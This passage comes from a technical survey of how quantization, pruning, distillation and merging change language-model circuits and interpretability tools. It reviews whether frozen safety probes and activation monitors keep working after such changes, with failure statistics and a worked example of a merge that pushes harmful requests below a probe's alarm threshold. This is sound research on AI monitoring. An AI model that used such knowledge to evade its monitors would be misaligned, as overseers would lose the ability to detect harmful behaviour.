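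In Pythia-410M, a loss of 0.5 in the heads' contribution caused no loss at the output, because other parts of the model compensated by about 0.55. In Pythia-12B, 0.38 of the 0.5 reached the output. Rounding the retrieval heads to 4 bits gave a similar result. The share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest, though not steadily.

The evidence on pruning is weaker. The researchers switched off half of the eligible attention heads, which is much cruder than deleting individual weights. Compensation declined with size when they chose "unlucky" sets that included many of the most important retrieval heads, but showed no clear trend with random sets. They also never pruned the heads that suppress the predicted name, although pruning in practice might remove some of them.

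The study supports a narrower claim than its subtitle, *Why Compression Hurts More as Language Models Scale*. Larger models repaired less of a given amount of damage in one circuit, but standard pruning may damage them less. In small models, outputs can stay the same while a circuit loses much of its contribution, so good answers after pruning are poor evidence that the circuits are intact.

### Sparsity imposed during training

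Training a model with very few nonzero weights can make it easier to understand, although pruning a finished model can damage its features. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. Magnitude pruning uses the same rule, but here the model keeps learning under it. They gradually reduced the share of weights kept to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models.

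They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, fixing everything outside the circuit at its average activation. These circuits had about 16 times fewer connections than circuits in ordinary models with the same training loss. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes double from single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

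Another circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the average and cause mistakes, and Gao and colleagues confirmed that it did in both the full sparse model and ordinary models of similar ability.

Zeros added after training need not have this effect, because the model has already spread its concepts across shared neurons. Suppose a network has to output a, given the inputs a and b, and uses two neurons:

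n₁ = a + b, n₂ = a − b, output = (n₁ + n₂)/2 = a

Neither neuron represents a alone. Deleting the connection from b to n₁ makes n₁ = a, but the output becomes (a + a − b)/2 = a − b/2, which is wrong, and n₂ still mixes a and b. A network trained with only one input connection per neuron would have to represent a in its own neuron. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) explains that in ordinary models, the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

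The amount of sparsity also affects how easy a model is to interpret. A neuron with 4,096 inputs keeps about 2,048 connections after 50% pruning, but only about four if one weight in a thousand remains. Wanda and SparseGPT try to keep each layer's outputs close to the original, so the better they succeed, the more of the original model's entangled computation they preserve. This helps an auditor who uses existing interpretability tools without retraining them, but it doesn't make the model easier to interpret.

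Sparse training is not yet a practical alternative for large models. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. They also struggled to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists this as a challenge.

One proposal for existing models is to train a sparse model alongside the ordinary one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. In a test on a four-layer model, changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translating that change into the ordinary model made the ordinary model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect.

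## Distillation and the reorganisation of circuits

Rounding and pruning alter the original model's weights. Distillation instead trains a student model to match the teacher's outputs, and the usual training objective has no term for the internals of either model.

### What the distillation loss constrains

For an input x, a language model gives every possible next token i a score fᵢ(x), called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, and distillation usually divides the logits by a temperature T first:

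pᵢ(x) = exp(fᵢ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)/T)

Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 1, but 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 2. A higher temperature makes the teacher's preferences among unlikely tokens count for more. The student then learns to minimize the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities pᵗ and its own, pˢ:

L = E_x [ Σᵢ pᵢᵗ(x) log( pᵢᵗ(x) / pᵢˢ(x) ) ]

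The average is over the training text, and L is zero when the two models give the same probabilities throughout it. Training changes the student's weights only according to how they affect these probabilities. Two students that give the same probabilities on the training text therefore have the same loss, even if they compute them differently. Inputs outside the training text don't affect the loss.

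A frozen probe often can't run on the student. A probe with 4,096 weights can't score a vector of 2,048 numbers. If the student has the teacher's width but half its layers, the probe will run, but someone has to decide which student layer corresponds to the teacher layer it was fitted on. There is also no reason to expect a student trained from random starting weights to store the same information along the same direction as the teacher. Researchers who compare teachers with students therefore mostly refit their tools or look for matching parts by hand.

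### Number sequences in GPT-2 and DistilGPT2

*Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) contains the most detailed manual comparison of a teacher and its student. The main teacher is the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and 124 million parameters. The student, DistilGPT2, has 6 layers and 82 million parameters, with the same width and number of attention heads per layer.

The task is to continue a number sequence hidden among other words, as in "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2". Each prompt contains four numbers and stops just before the fifth. Haskins and Adams measured the logit of the correct number minus the logit of the last number in the prompt. This difference averaged 6.11 in GPT-2, the teacher, and 3.75 in DistilGPT2, the student. At those averages, the correct number is about 450 times as likely as the last number in the prompt for GPT-2 and about 43 times as likely for DistilGPT2.

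To find each model's circuit, they replaced the activations of one head or MLP at a time with averages from prompts with scrambled numbers. They kept the components whose replacement lowered the logit difference by at least 20% of its original value, and tested the connections between components in a similar way. When they replaced everything outside the circuits, both models retained about 80% of the logit difference. Replacing only the circuits pushed the difference slightly below zero.

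Four heads in the teacher were especially influential. One detects numbers by attending from each number to earlier ones. A "mover" head carries information about the numbers to the final token, and a "successor" head attends from the final token to the last number and helps produce the next one. The student has counterparts to these three heads but not to the fourth, which attends to earlier occurrences of the same token.

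| Role | Teacher head | Student head | Fall in logit difference, teacher | Fall in logit difference, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-member detection | Layer 1, head 5 | None found | 28% | – |
| Numeral detection | Layer 4, head 4 | Layer 2, head 4 | 33% | 88% |
| Numeral mover | Layer 7, head 11 | Layer 3, head 11 | 42% | 73% |
| Successor | Layer 9, head 1 | Layer 4, head 1 | 35% | 78% |

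Haskins and Adams attribute the student's larger falls to a lack of backup heads. In the teacher, for example, head 10 in layer 4 (counting layers from 0) also seems to detect numbers, so the model can partly compensate for the loss of head 4.

Haskins and Adams compared the MLPs by the three main directions of variation in their activations. The student's layer 4 MLP resembled the teacher's layer 9 and layer 10 MLPs, with cosine similarities of 0.63 and 0.69. The correct next number also first emerges at these layers in each model. They conclude that the student merged the two teacher MLPs into one. The evidence supports the correspondence reasonably well, but merging is a stronger claim, because the student's MLP would also resemble both teacher MLPs if those two were similar to each other. The teacher's layer 8 MLP, which slightly favours repeating the last number, has no clear counterpart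 in the student.

Refitted probes could read the individual numbers perfectly from layer 6 onwards in the teacher and from layer 4 onwards in the student. Their best accuracy on the next number, which the model has to compute, was 94% in the teacher and 78% in the student.

### How much more fragile is the student?

The percentages in the table make the student look more fragile than it is, because its starting point is lower. Removing the mover head reduces the teacher's result by 2.55 logits (42% of 6.11) and the student's by nearly the same amount, 2.73 (73% of 3.75). The reductions differ more for the successor head (2.14 for the teacher and 2.91 for the student) and for numeral detection (2.03 and 3.29).

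Haskins and Adams repeated the ablations on two other teacher-student pairs: BERT and DistilBERT, which fill in missing words using the text on both sides, and Llama-3.1-8B and its 4-billion-parameter student, Minitron. They removed each attention head and MLP one at a time and averaged the resulting drops in performance.

| Teacher and student | Average fall, teacher | Average fall, student | Ratio |
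|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, DistilGPT2 | 3.06% | 12.24% | 4.0 |
| BERT, DistilBERT | 6.26% | 16.89% | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Minitron-4B | 0.84% | 2.20% | 2.6 |

All three students have half as many layers as their teachers, and so half as many components. If each model divided the task evenly among its components, halving their number would double the average fall without making the computation less redundant. The measured ratios are all above two, so the students are probably somewhat more fragile, but much of the difference would be expected in any model with half the layers.

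The same problem affects a test on short factual questions, in which 1.89% of Minitron's components and 0.66% of Llama's lowered performance by more than 10% when removed. Llama has 32 heads and one MLP in each of its 32 layers, so these shares are about 10 of 528 components in the student and 7 of 1,056 in the teacher. The difference is clearer on the number sequences, where eight of Minitron's components and two of Llama's lowered performance by at least 20% when removed.

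The last MLP is an exception in the BERT pair. Its activations are very similar in the teacher and the student, with a cosine similarity of 0.93, but removing it lowers the teacher's logit difference by 77% and the student's by only 5%. An auditor who carried the teacher's circuit diagram over to the student by matching activations would wrongly mark the student's MLP as critical for this task.

Haskins and Adams also suggest that the students will perform worse on unusual inputs. They cite earlier work on distilled models to support this, but in their own experiments they damage components and don't test such inputs.

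### Did distillation cause the changes?

The matched heads in GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 have the same numbers within their layers (4, 11 and 1). The order of heads in a layer is arbitrary, so a student trained from random initial weights would match all three numbers by chance about once in 1,728 times.

A more likely explanation is that the student began as a partial copy of the teacher. *A Short Study on Compressing Decoder-Based Language Models* (Li, El Mesbahi and colleagues, 2021) reports that DistilBERT started from its teacher's layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11. The model card for Hugging Face's *DistilGPT2* describes a similar training procedure. If DistilGPT2 used the same layers, its layers 2, 3 and 4 began as copies of GPT-2's layers 4, 7 and 9, which is where the matched heads are. The missing head was in GPT-2's layer 1 and the missing MLP in its layer 8, and neither layer would have been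 copied.

A second case study also fits this pattern. On the task with Mary, John and the drink, head 11 in the student's layer 2 is nearly identical to head 11 in the teacher's layer 4, which attends to the previous token. A head from the teacher's layer 5, which is not on the list, has only a weak counterpart in the student.

Haskins and Adams suggest that the student dropped the similar-member head because it was not useful enough to keep. The head may instead have been in a layer that wasn't copied to the student. The second explanation is an inference from the head numbers. The matched heads in the BERT pair don't line up in the same way, although the head that DistilBERT lacks was also in layer 1.

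Minitron's developers removed half of Llama's layers and then trained the rest on the teacher's outputs, so these experiments mostly describe what happens when developers delete layers and use distillation to repair the damage. A student that started from random weights might share much less of its teacher's structure.

The experiments also cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of having fewer layers, because they include no model of the student's size trained without a teacher. Li and colleagues made suitable models years ago by copying six of GPT-2's layers and training them further on ordinary text. Before any fine-tuning, one of these models had a perplexity of 45.19 on Wikipedia text, compared with 45.26 for DistilGPT2. Li and colleagues compared the models only on performance. If ablations impaired this model as much as they impair DistilGPT2, having fewer layers would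 be a better explanation than distillation for the missing backup heads. A third model, trained from random weights, would show how much the result depends on the copied layers.

DistilGPT2 also doesn't preserve GPT-2's behaviour well. Hugging Face reports that its perplexity after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text is 21.1, against 16.3 for GPT-2. When the sequences use words such as "four, five, six" instead of digits, GPT-2's logit difference is 3.81 and DistilGPT2's is −1.64, which means the student usually gives a higher logit to repeating the last number than to continuing the sequence. Some of its circuits differ from the teacher's because it has lost the abilities that the teacher's circuits supported.

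DistilGPT2's circuit may be easier to study than its teacher's, even though it is more fragile. Removing one head at a time understates each head's importance when backup heads compensate for the loss, and DistilGPT2 has fewer backup heads. Its successor head also does less copying. In the teacher, this head's direct contribution to the output ranks the correct next number among its top five tokens in 87% of cases, but it also ranks the last number in the input among the top five in 59%. In the student, the figures are 97% and 4%. Haskins and Adams also found a much smaller circuit in the student. An auditor starting afresh might therefore have less work with the student than with the teacher, even though the teacher's circuit diagram no longer applies.

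### A score for internal alignment

Comparing circuits by hand takes too long for large models, so Haskins and Adams propose a score that a program can compute for a given task. It has three steps:

1. Remove each component c and record the fall in logit difference. Divide by the largest fall in the same model to get an influence I(c) between 0 and 1.
2. Match each teacher component with the student component of the same type whose activations are most similar. Call the similarity S.
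3. Average S × (1 − |I_T − I_S|) over all the matched pairs, where I_T and I_S are the influences of the teacher's and the student's component.

Suppose a teacher head with an influence of 0.8 is matched to a student head with an influence of 0.5, and their similarity is 0.9. Their term is 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.63. If their influences were equal, the term would be 0.9.

The next table compares the score with the two models' logit differences. The samples are larger than those above, so a few figures differ slightly.

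| Pair | Task | Teacher's logit difference | Student's logit difference | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Minitron | Number sequence | 4.18 | 4.87 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, DistilGPT2 | Number sequence | 6.12 | 3.92 | 0.95 |
| GPT-2, DistilGPT2 | Number words | 3.85 | −1.68 | 0.94 |
| GPT-2, DistilGPT2 | Mary and John | 3.16 | −0.54 | 0.92 |
| BERT, DistilBERT | Number sequence | 0.72 | −0.17 | 0.89 |
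| BERT, DistilBERT | Number words | −0.08 | −0.73 | 0.84 |

Model pairs with a smaller gap in outputs do not always have higher alignment. On number sequences, the GPT-2 pair has higher alignment than the BERT pair, even though its output gap is 2.20 and the BERT pair's is 0.88. Haskins and Adams take this as evidence that models can produce similar outputs through different computations.

The BERT results only weakly support that conclusion, because neither model does these tasks well. On number words, the gap between them is small because both fail, with negative logit differences. In the GPT-2 rows, DistilGPT2 can't continue number words or name Mary, yet its alignment on those tasks is above 0.9. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that the student has a working version of the teacher's circuit.

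How the score averages its terms helps explain this. GPT-2 has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, and most of them have little influence on any one task. Two matched components with no influence still contribute their full similarity to the average. If a crucial head's term dropped from 0.9 to 0, the overall score would drop by only 0.9/156, or about 0.006. Dividing by the largest fall in each model also hides fragility, because doubling every fall in the student would leave its influences unchanged.

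The score also has a narrow working range, since GPT-2 and DistilBERT still get 0.77 on number sequences even though they have different architectures and are not teacher and student. The score seems to depend on the sample too. With the same method, the GPT-2 pair scored 0.95 on 384 examples and 0.87 on 100, a much larger difference than the reported margins of error of about 0.001. The three pairs stayed in the same order under nine variants of the method, so the score may be somewhat useful for ranking candidate students under identical conditions.

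### Adding internal components to the loss

If matching outputs leaves the inside of the student free, a developer can add a term that constrains it. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, do this for the attention heads in a known circuit. Their loss is

L = L_task + λ Σ (1 − CKA)

L_task rewards the student for giving the teacher's answers, the sum runs over matched pairs of heads, and λ is 0.5. CKA, or centered kernel alignment, measures whether inputs that have similar activations in one head also have similar activations in the other. For a batch of m inputs, it takes the m × m table of dot products between the student head's activations, K, and the corresponding table for the teacher head, L. After subtracting averages from both tables, it computes

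CKA = tr(KL) / √( tr(KK) × tr(LL) )

The CKA score lies between 0 and 1, and rotating one head's activations doesn't change it. Both tables are m × m even if the heads have different widths, so CKA can compare models of different sizes.

The teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and the students had 1 and 3 billion parameters. In the entity-tracking task, the model reads which object is in which box and must name the contents of one box. In the theory-of-mind task, it must work out what a character believes about an object after a change the character may not have seen. Wadhwa and colleagues trained only the student's circuit heads, about 11–15% of its attention heads. The table gives the 3-billion-parameter student's accuracy.

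| Training | Entity tracking | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary distillation, all weights | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads only | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Same, plus CKA with randomly matched heads | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Same, plus CKA between whole layers | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Same, plus CKA with matched heads (circuit distillation) | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| The teacher itself | 0.85 | 0.76 |

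Circuit distillation did best on both tasks, and the smaller student showed the same pattern. Its advantage over aligning whole layers was not statistically significant for the 3-billion-parameter student on theory of mind.

Any kind of extra guidance could have improved the student's accuracy, so Wadhwa and colleagues also used prompts it had not seen in training to check whether the 1-billion-parameter student had acquired the teacher's way of tracking entities.

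| Measure | Before training | Teacher's answers only | Circuit distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA between matched heads | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Attention that three key heads pay to the correct object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Rank correlation between the matched heads' causal importance | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

The rise in CKA is unsurprising, since the loss directly optimises it. The other two measures are more convincing because the loss doesn't include them. The middle column is also direct evidence that matching outputs does little to constrain a model's internals. Training on the teacher's answers raised this student's accuracy from 0.68 to 0.73 but hardly made its heads more like the teacher's.

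Wadhwa and colleagues pair teacher and student heads whose removal causes similar losses of accuracy, but they measure both losses from the student's baseline. The baseline cancels out, so in effect they pair heads whose removal leaves the two models with similar accuracy. For example, if removing a head lowers a student's accuracy from 0.72 to 0.70, a loss of 2 points, its match in a teacher at 0.85 is a head whose removal also leaves 0.70, a loss of 15 points. This pairing still works far better than a random one, but a more careful match might work better still.

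Circuit distillation needs access to the teacher's weights, a known circuit, and a student that can already do the task to some degree. It also doesn't make the teacher's probes directly usable on the student. Because CKA ignores rotation, two heads with a score of 1 could still represent the same information along different directions, and an auditor would then have to align or refit the probe.

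### Features before and after distillation

Crosscoders, which Elluru and colleagues used to study pruning, let researchers compare two models' features without matching them by hand. Each feature has a direction in each model, and the direction's length shows how much the feature contributes to that model. If the length is 1 in the original and 3 in the distilled version, the distilled version's share of the total is 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75. A share of 0.5 means the feature contributes equally to both models.

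In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) trained crosscoders on three Qwen models, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and on the versions that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1. Most features had shares near 0.5, meaning that the original and distilled models represented them about equally strongly. The features most specific to the distilled models included some for self-correction, often active around the word "wait", and some for checking a calculation. Adding one feature's direction to the activations could make a distilled model reason at great length about "What is 5-1?", while adding another's made its reasoning much shorter. The largest model seemed to have more features of its own than the smaller ones.

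They also tested whether pairs of related words form parallelograms in the activations, as in "man is to woman as king is to queen". The original 1.5-billion-parameter model generally did better than its distilled version, but at 14 billion parameters the distilled version did better on every type of relation. Larger distilled models may have more orderly representations, although three sizes are too few to establish a trend.

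These crosscoders compare each student with its own version before distillation and leave out R1, so the results can't show whether the new features came from the teacher. This type of crosscoder can also make a shared feature look unique to one model, because its training penalizes the length of each feature's direction in each model and can shrink a direction to zero where the feature is real but minor. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) addresses this problem. Baek and Tegmark found that removing reasoning features lowered the scores of words such as "Wait" and "Therefore" in the distilled models but not in the originals. But that test included every relevant feature with a share above 0.5, and many of these may be ordinary features present in both models.

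A newer study, *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), found no new features. It used a crosscoder without this penalty and included the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own solutions and the teacher supplies next-token probabilities at every step. The student was Baek and Tegmark's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, which Yu and colleagues trained further with three different teachers.

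Two of the teachers had features that were largely their own, 42 for one and 30 for the other. The student's share of these was 0.19 both before and after distillation. No frequently used feature appeared or disappeared, and for over 98% of these features, the frequency of activation changed by less than 20%. The teacher that changed the student most had some of its largest effects on features for words at which the reasoning can change direction. After distillation, a feature for "Wait" was active 35% less often than in the original student, close to the teacher's 34%.

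The two studies may not conflict. The student in the second study had already been distilled from R1, so it could have gained its reasoning features then. Yu and colleagues also trained an undistilled model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on a teacher's written solutions before on-policy distillation. That added no features either, but the training was narrower, covering only mathematics. Applying the newer crosscoder to Baek and Tegmark's original pairs would help show whether the unique features are real.

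The most useful result for an auditor is that a crosscoder fitted before the training on written solutions still worked after it. Yu and colleagues found that the frozen crosscoder reconstructed the student's activations equally well before and after. They also used it to measure how the training had changed each feature, and added those changes to the activations of a student that had skipped the training. Average accuracy on three mathematics competitions rose from 18.6% to 21.3%, close to the 21.9% of the student with the extra training. Assigning the same changes to the wrong features lowered accuracy to 15.9%. The crosscoder's features therefore still had the right effects.

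Averages can stay stable even when results on individual inputs change, as with the flipped answers in quantized models. About one in ten of the features active on a given token was different after on-policy distillation. One of the three teachers hardly changed the student's predictions, so stable features are to be expected in that case.

### Probes on much narrower students

In all these crosscoder experiments, the student was already a working language model before distillation. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) examines what a student can represent when it is much narrower than its teacher. Sarkar and Deka distilled Pythia-410M, whose residual stream has 1,024 dimensions, into students that also had 24 layers but ranged in width from 128 to 1,024.

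Their theory starts from the fact that a model can store more features than it has coordinates if few are active at once. If each feature is inactive on a share α of tokens, they estimate the number of features per coordinate as

g(α) = 1 / ( (1 − α) ln(1/(1 − α)) )

An SAE trained on the teacher's layer 12 had 28,665 features in use and α ≈ 0.992, so g is about 27 features per coordinate. A student with 128 coordinates would have room for about 3,400 features and lose the other 88%.

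Refitted probes nevertheless recognised questions, French, computer code, sports, legal text and medical text almost as accurately in this student as in the teacher. Accuracy changed by about 1.3 percentage points on average. It fell from 99.4% to 98.9% for French and from 96.5% to 94.1% for sports, but rose from 84.0% to 86.9% for code. Sarkar and Deka conclude that broad concepts survive because hundreds of features represent each one, while the losses affect fine detail.

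The 88% is a prediction, and they did not check which features the student actually lost. The concepts are also easy to detect. The probes use an average over all the tokens in a passage, and vocabulary alone is enough to identify a passage in French or about sport, so even a badly trained student might pass. A probe for something subtler, such as whether the model is being deceptive, could depend on detail that a narrow student drops. Width is also not the only limit. The student as wide as its teacher should have lost under 4% of the features, but its distillation loss was 44% of the narrowest student's.

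The teacher's probes could have run unchanged only on that full-width student, but Sarkar and Deka refitted the probes for every model. The frozen probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* could still rank requests, but they were fitted on the student's own base model, whose weights the distilled version had inherited. A separate teacher does not share that starting point with the student.

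## Merging and the transfer of probes between parent models

A probe fitted on one parent runs on the merged model because the two models have the same architecture, but its scores may no longer be useful. Although each merged weight is a simple function of the parents' weights, activations depend on the weights through many nonlinear steps.

### Averaging weights and adding task vectors

Let θ_A and θ_B be the lists of all the weights in two models. Weight averaging sets

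θ = (θ_A + θ_B)/2

Most merges combine models that developers fine-tuned (trained further on a particular task) from the same base model, θ₀. The difference τ_A = θ_A − θ₀ is A's task vector. Task arithmetic adds scaled task vectors to the base:

θ = θ₀ + λ(τ_A + τ_B)

Suppose a weight is 1.0 in the base, 1.4 in A and 0.8 in B. The task vectors contain 0.4 and −0.2 for this weight, which sum to 0.2, so λ = 0.5 gives 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.1, the average of 1.4 and 0.8. Averaging the weights of two parents is therefore the same as task arithmetic with λ = 0.5. Developers can also choose a different λ, or a separate coefficient for each parent.

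TIES and DARE edit the task vectors before combining them. TIES discards small changes and, where the parents' changes have opposite signs, keeps only those with the dominant sign. DARE deletes changes at random and scales up the rest. SLERP interpolates between two parents' weights along an arc instead of a straight line.

### When a merge preserves behaviour

Merging works best when the parents are close together in weight space. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a bound for the average of two models. If ℓ is the loss on some data and K limits how quickly the slope of ℓ can change, then

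ℓ((θ_A + θ_B)/2) − (ℓ(θ_A) + ℓ(θ_B))/2 ≤ (K/8) ‖θ_A − θ_B‖²

Halving the distance between the parents reduces the right-hand side to a quarter of its value. Models fine-tuned from the same base model usually stay close to it, and therefore to each other.

The bound compares the merged model with the average of its parents, not with the better one. If A has a loss of 1 on its own task and B has a loss of 3, the merged model could have a loss of up to 2 even if the right-hand side were zero. A shared base therefore does not guarantee that both parents' abilities survive. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two fine-tuned versions of Gemma-3-1B, one trained to classify how harmful a request is and the other to refuse jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). All four merging methods they tried produced a model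 that still refused 81–85% of jailbreaks but classified harm with at most 12.9% accuracy. The refusal model had the larger task vector in every layer, which they think let it dominate. They measured only behaviour, so a probe might still find the harm level in the merged model's activations.

Models trained separately from random weights usually can't be averaged directly, because their neurons are in unrelated orders. Take two networks that compute the same function of a and b:

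- Network A: n₁ = ReLU(a), n₂ = ReLU(b), output = n₁ − n₂.
- Network B: n₁ = ReLU(b), n₂ = ReLU(a), output = n₂ − n₁.

In the average of the two networks, both neurons compute ReLU((a + b)/2) and both output weights are zero, so the output is always zero. Swapping B's neurons before averaging avoids this. In real networks, software searches for the permutation that best matches the neurons, and sometimes rescales the merged activations afterwards. In transformers, the residual streams may differ by a rotation as well. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports that large pretrained transformers can also have low loss along the entire straight line between their weights.

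If a developer rearranges B to match A before merging them, A's probe can run unchanged on the merged model, but B's probe needs the same rearrangement as B.

### How a parent's probe can fail

Let s(θ) be the score that A's probe gives an input when the model has weights θ. If the task vectors are small, the score changes roughly in proportion to them:

s(θ₀ + λτ_A + λτ_B) ≈ s(θ₀) + λΔ_A + λΔ_B

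Here Δ_A and Δ_B are the changes in score that each full task vector would cause on its own. This first-order approximation ignores curvature and any interaction between the two changes.

Suppose an auditor fits a probe on parent model A and sets its alarm threshold at 1.5. Harmful requests score 0 in the base model and 2 in A, because fine-tuning moved their activations by 2 along the probe's direction. Training parent model B on medical text happened to move the activations of harmless medical questions by 2.4 along the same direction.

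| Request | Base | Parent A | Parent B | Merged model, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmless, medical | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Harmless, other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The merged model contains only half of A's change, so harmful requests score 1 and the alarm misses them. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would fix this if users never asked medical questions, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful requests also flags the medical ones. The auditor would have to refit the probe, which would work only if some other direction separates the two groups. If B had moved every request by the same amount, a new threshold would have been enough.

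### Testing the approximation

In the table, each of the merged model's scores is the average of its two parents' scores. Real models can come close to this. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines models fine-tuned from one checkpoint on different tasks. Interpolating between their weights produced a model whose activations had nearly the same direction and length as the same interpolation of the parents' activations.

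An auditor with access to both parents could therefore predict the effect of a merge by running A's probe on both A and B and averaging the scores. The prediction could still be wrong for a particular probe, because two long vectors can be nearly parallel and still differ noticeably along the probe's direction.

Calculating Δ_B from the gradient at the base model is less reliable. In *Watch Where You Linearize*, Hidekel and Raviv (2026) tried to predict how an image classifier's outputs would change after adding a fifth of another classifier's task vector. Predictions from a derivative at the classifier itself had an average cosine of 0.95 with the real change, compared with 0.12 for a derivative at the shared base. For complete merges, a single derivative at the classifier gave cosines of 0.67 to 0.79, and using two derivatives along the path to the merged model raised them to 0.96–0.99.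 The formula above therefore helps explain the failure but is a poor way to calculate its size. Hidekel and Raviv measured outputs, so middle layers might behave differently.

### Evidence about frozen tools

No published study seems to apply a frozen safety probe from one parent to a merge of two language models, or to trace a circuit through such a merge. The available evidence comes from image classifiers and from other kinds of update.

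*Representation Surgery for Multi-Task Model Merging* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) merged eight image models, each fine-tuned on a different task. Each task keeps its own classifier on top of the merged network, so the classifier is in effect a frozen tool. Average accuracy was 65.8% with weight averaging and 69.1% with task arithmetic, compared with 90.5% for the separate models. The merged network's final activations differed clearly from each parent's. A follow-up, *SurgeryV2* (2024), reports that the difference exists at every layer and grows with depth. A probe on an early layer might therefore be safer.

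Much of this loss seems to come from misalignment between the merged network's activations and the parent's. Yang and colleagues trained a small module for each task to correct this, without using labels. With task arithmetic, this raised accuracy to 85.8% at best. The module receives only the merged network's activations, so they must still have contained the information it used. A similar module might repair a frozen safety probe, though this experiment merged eight models at once, which is a harsher test than merging two.

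*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) is the closest test of safety probes on language models. Duan fitted probes on two chat models and applied them unchanged after various updates. In the updates labelled "merged LoRA", Duan fine-tuned an adapter, a small add-on to the weights, and then folded it into the model. This is task arithmetic with one task vector and λ = 1, so there is no second parent.

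The probes' AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of these tests, compared with 1.9% after quantization. Across all updates, such drops were most common for probes that detect personal data (57%) and least common for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe (8%). In a smaller set of tests, refitting the probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so most of the information had survived. Realigning the activations without labels also repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70.

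Merging two parents, A and B, partly removes A's own change and adds B's, and a frozen probe from A has to work despite both. These results therefore suggest that auditors should expect frozen probes to fail fairly often, but they don't give a failure rate for merges.

AUC can also miss failures that a new threshold would fix. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later release or training stage. In the worst case, false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12% of harmless prompts. When Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 replaced v0.1, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts brought false alarms back to the target in all nine tests in the study's first phase,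 most of which compared a base model with its chat version. None of these updates was a merge of two parents, but a merge could shift scores in the same way.

### Refitted probes on merged Qwen models

In *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, Sigrist and Waldis (2025) examined the behaviour and internals of merged language models. They merged the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Instruct model with the Coder model and, separately, with the Math model, using weight averaging, SLERP, task arithmetic, TIES and a combination of DARE and TIES.

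The merged models mostly scored between their two parents on benchmarks of reasoning, science and general knowledge. Hard mathematics problems were an exception, and TIES and DARE-TIES often did worse than both parents. SLERP did best, even though the more elaborate methods are meant to reduce conflicts between the parents.

Sigrist and Waldis probed the models' internals with more than 160 language tasks, such as identifying grammatical properties of words and sentences. The merged models often did better than both parents on word and sentence structure, especially when the second parent was the Math model. Results on reasoning, meaning and discourse changed less. Benchmark rankings correlated only weakly with probe rankings, so a merged model with mediocre benchmark scores can still have activations that are easy to read with probes.

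The researchers fitted new probes on the last layer of each model, so the study doesn't test frozen monitors. A probe fitted on the Instruct model might fail on a merged model even if a newly fitted probe performs better there than on either parent. Merging may only have made some grammatical properties easier for a linear classifier to read. The paper describes the improvement as an increase in encoded information, but the grammatical information is already in the input sentence. Whether the same holds for deception or harmful intent is unknown.

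### SAE features in a merged model

In *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, Horn and Elliott (2024) followed SAE features through a merge of two one-layer transformers. They trained a base model on English and Python, fine-tuned one copy on the programming language Lua and another on children's stories, and merged the two with SLERP. They trained a new SAE on each model and counted two features as the same if their activations correlated above 0.8.

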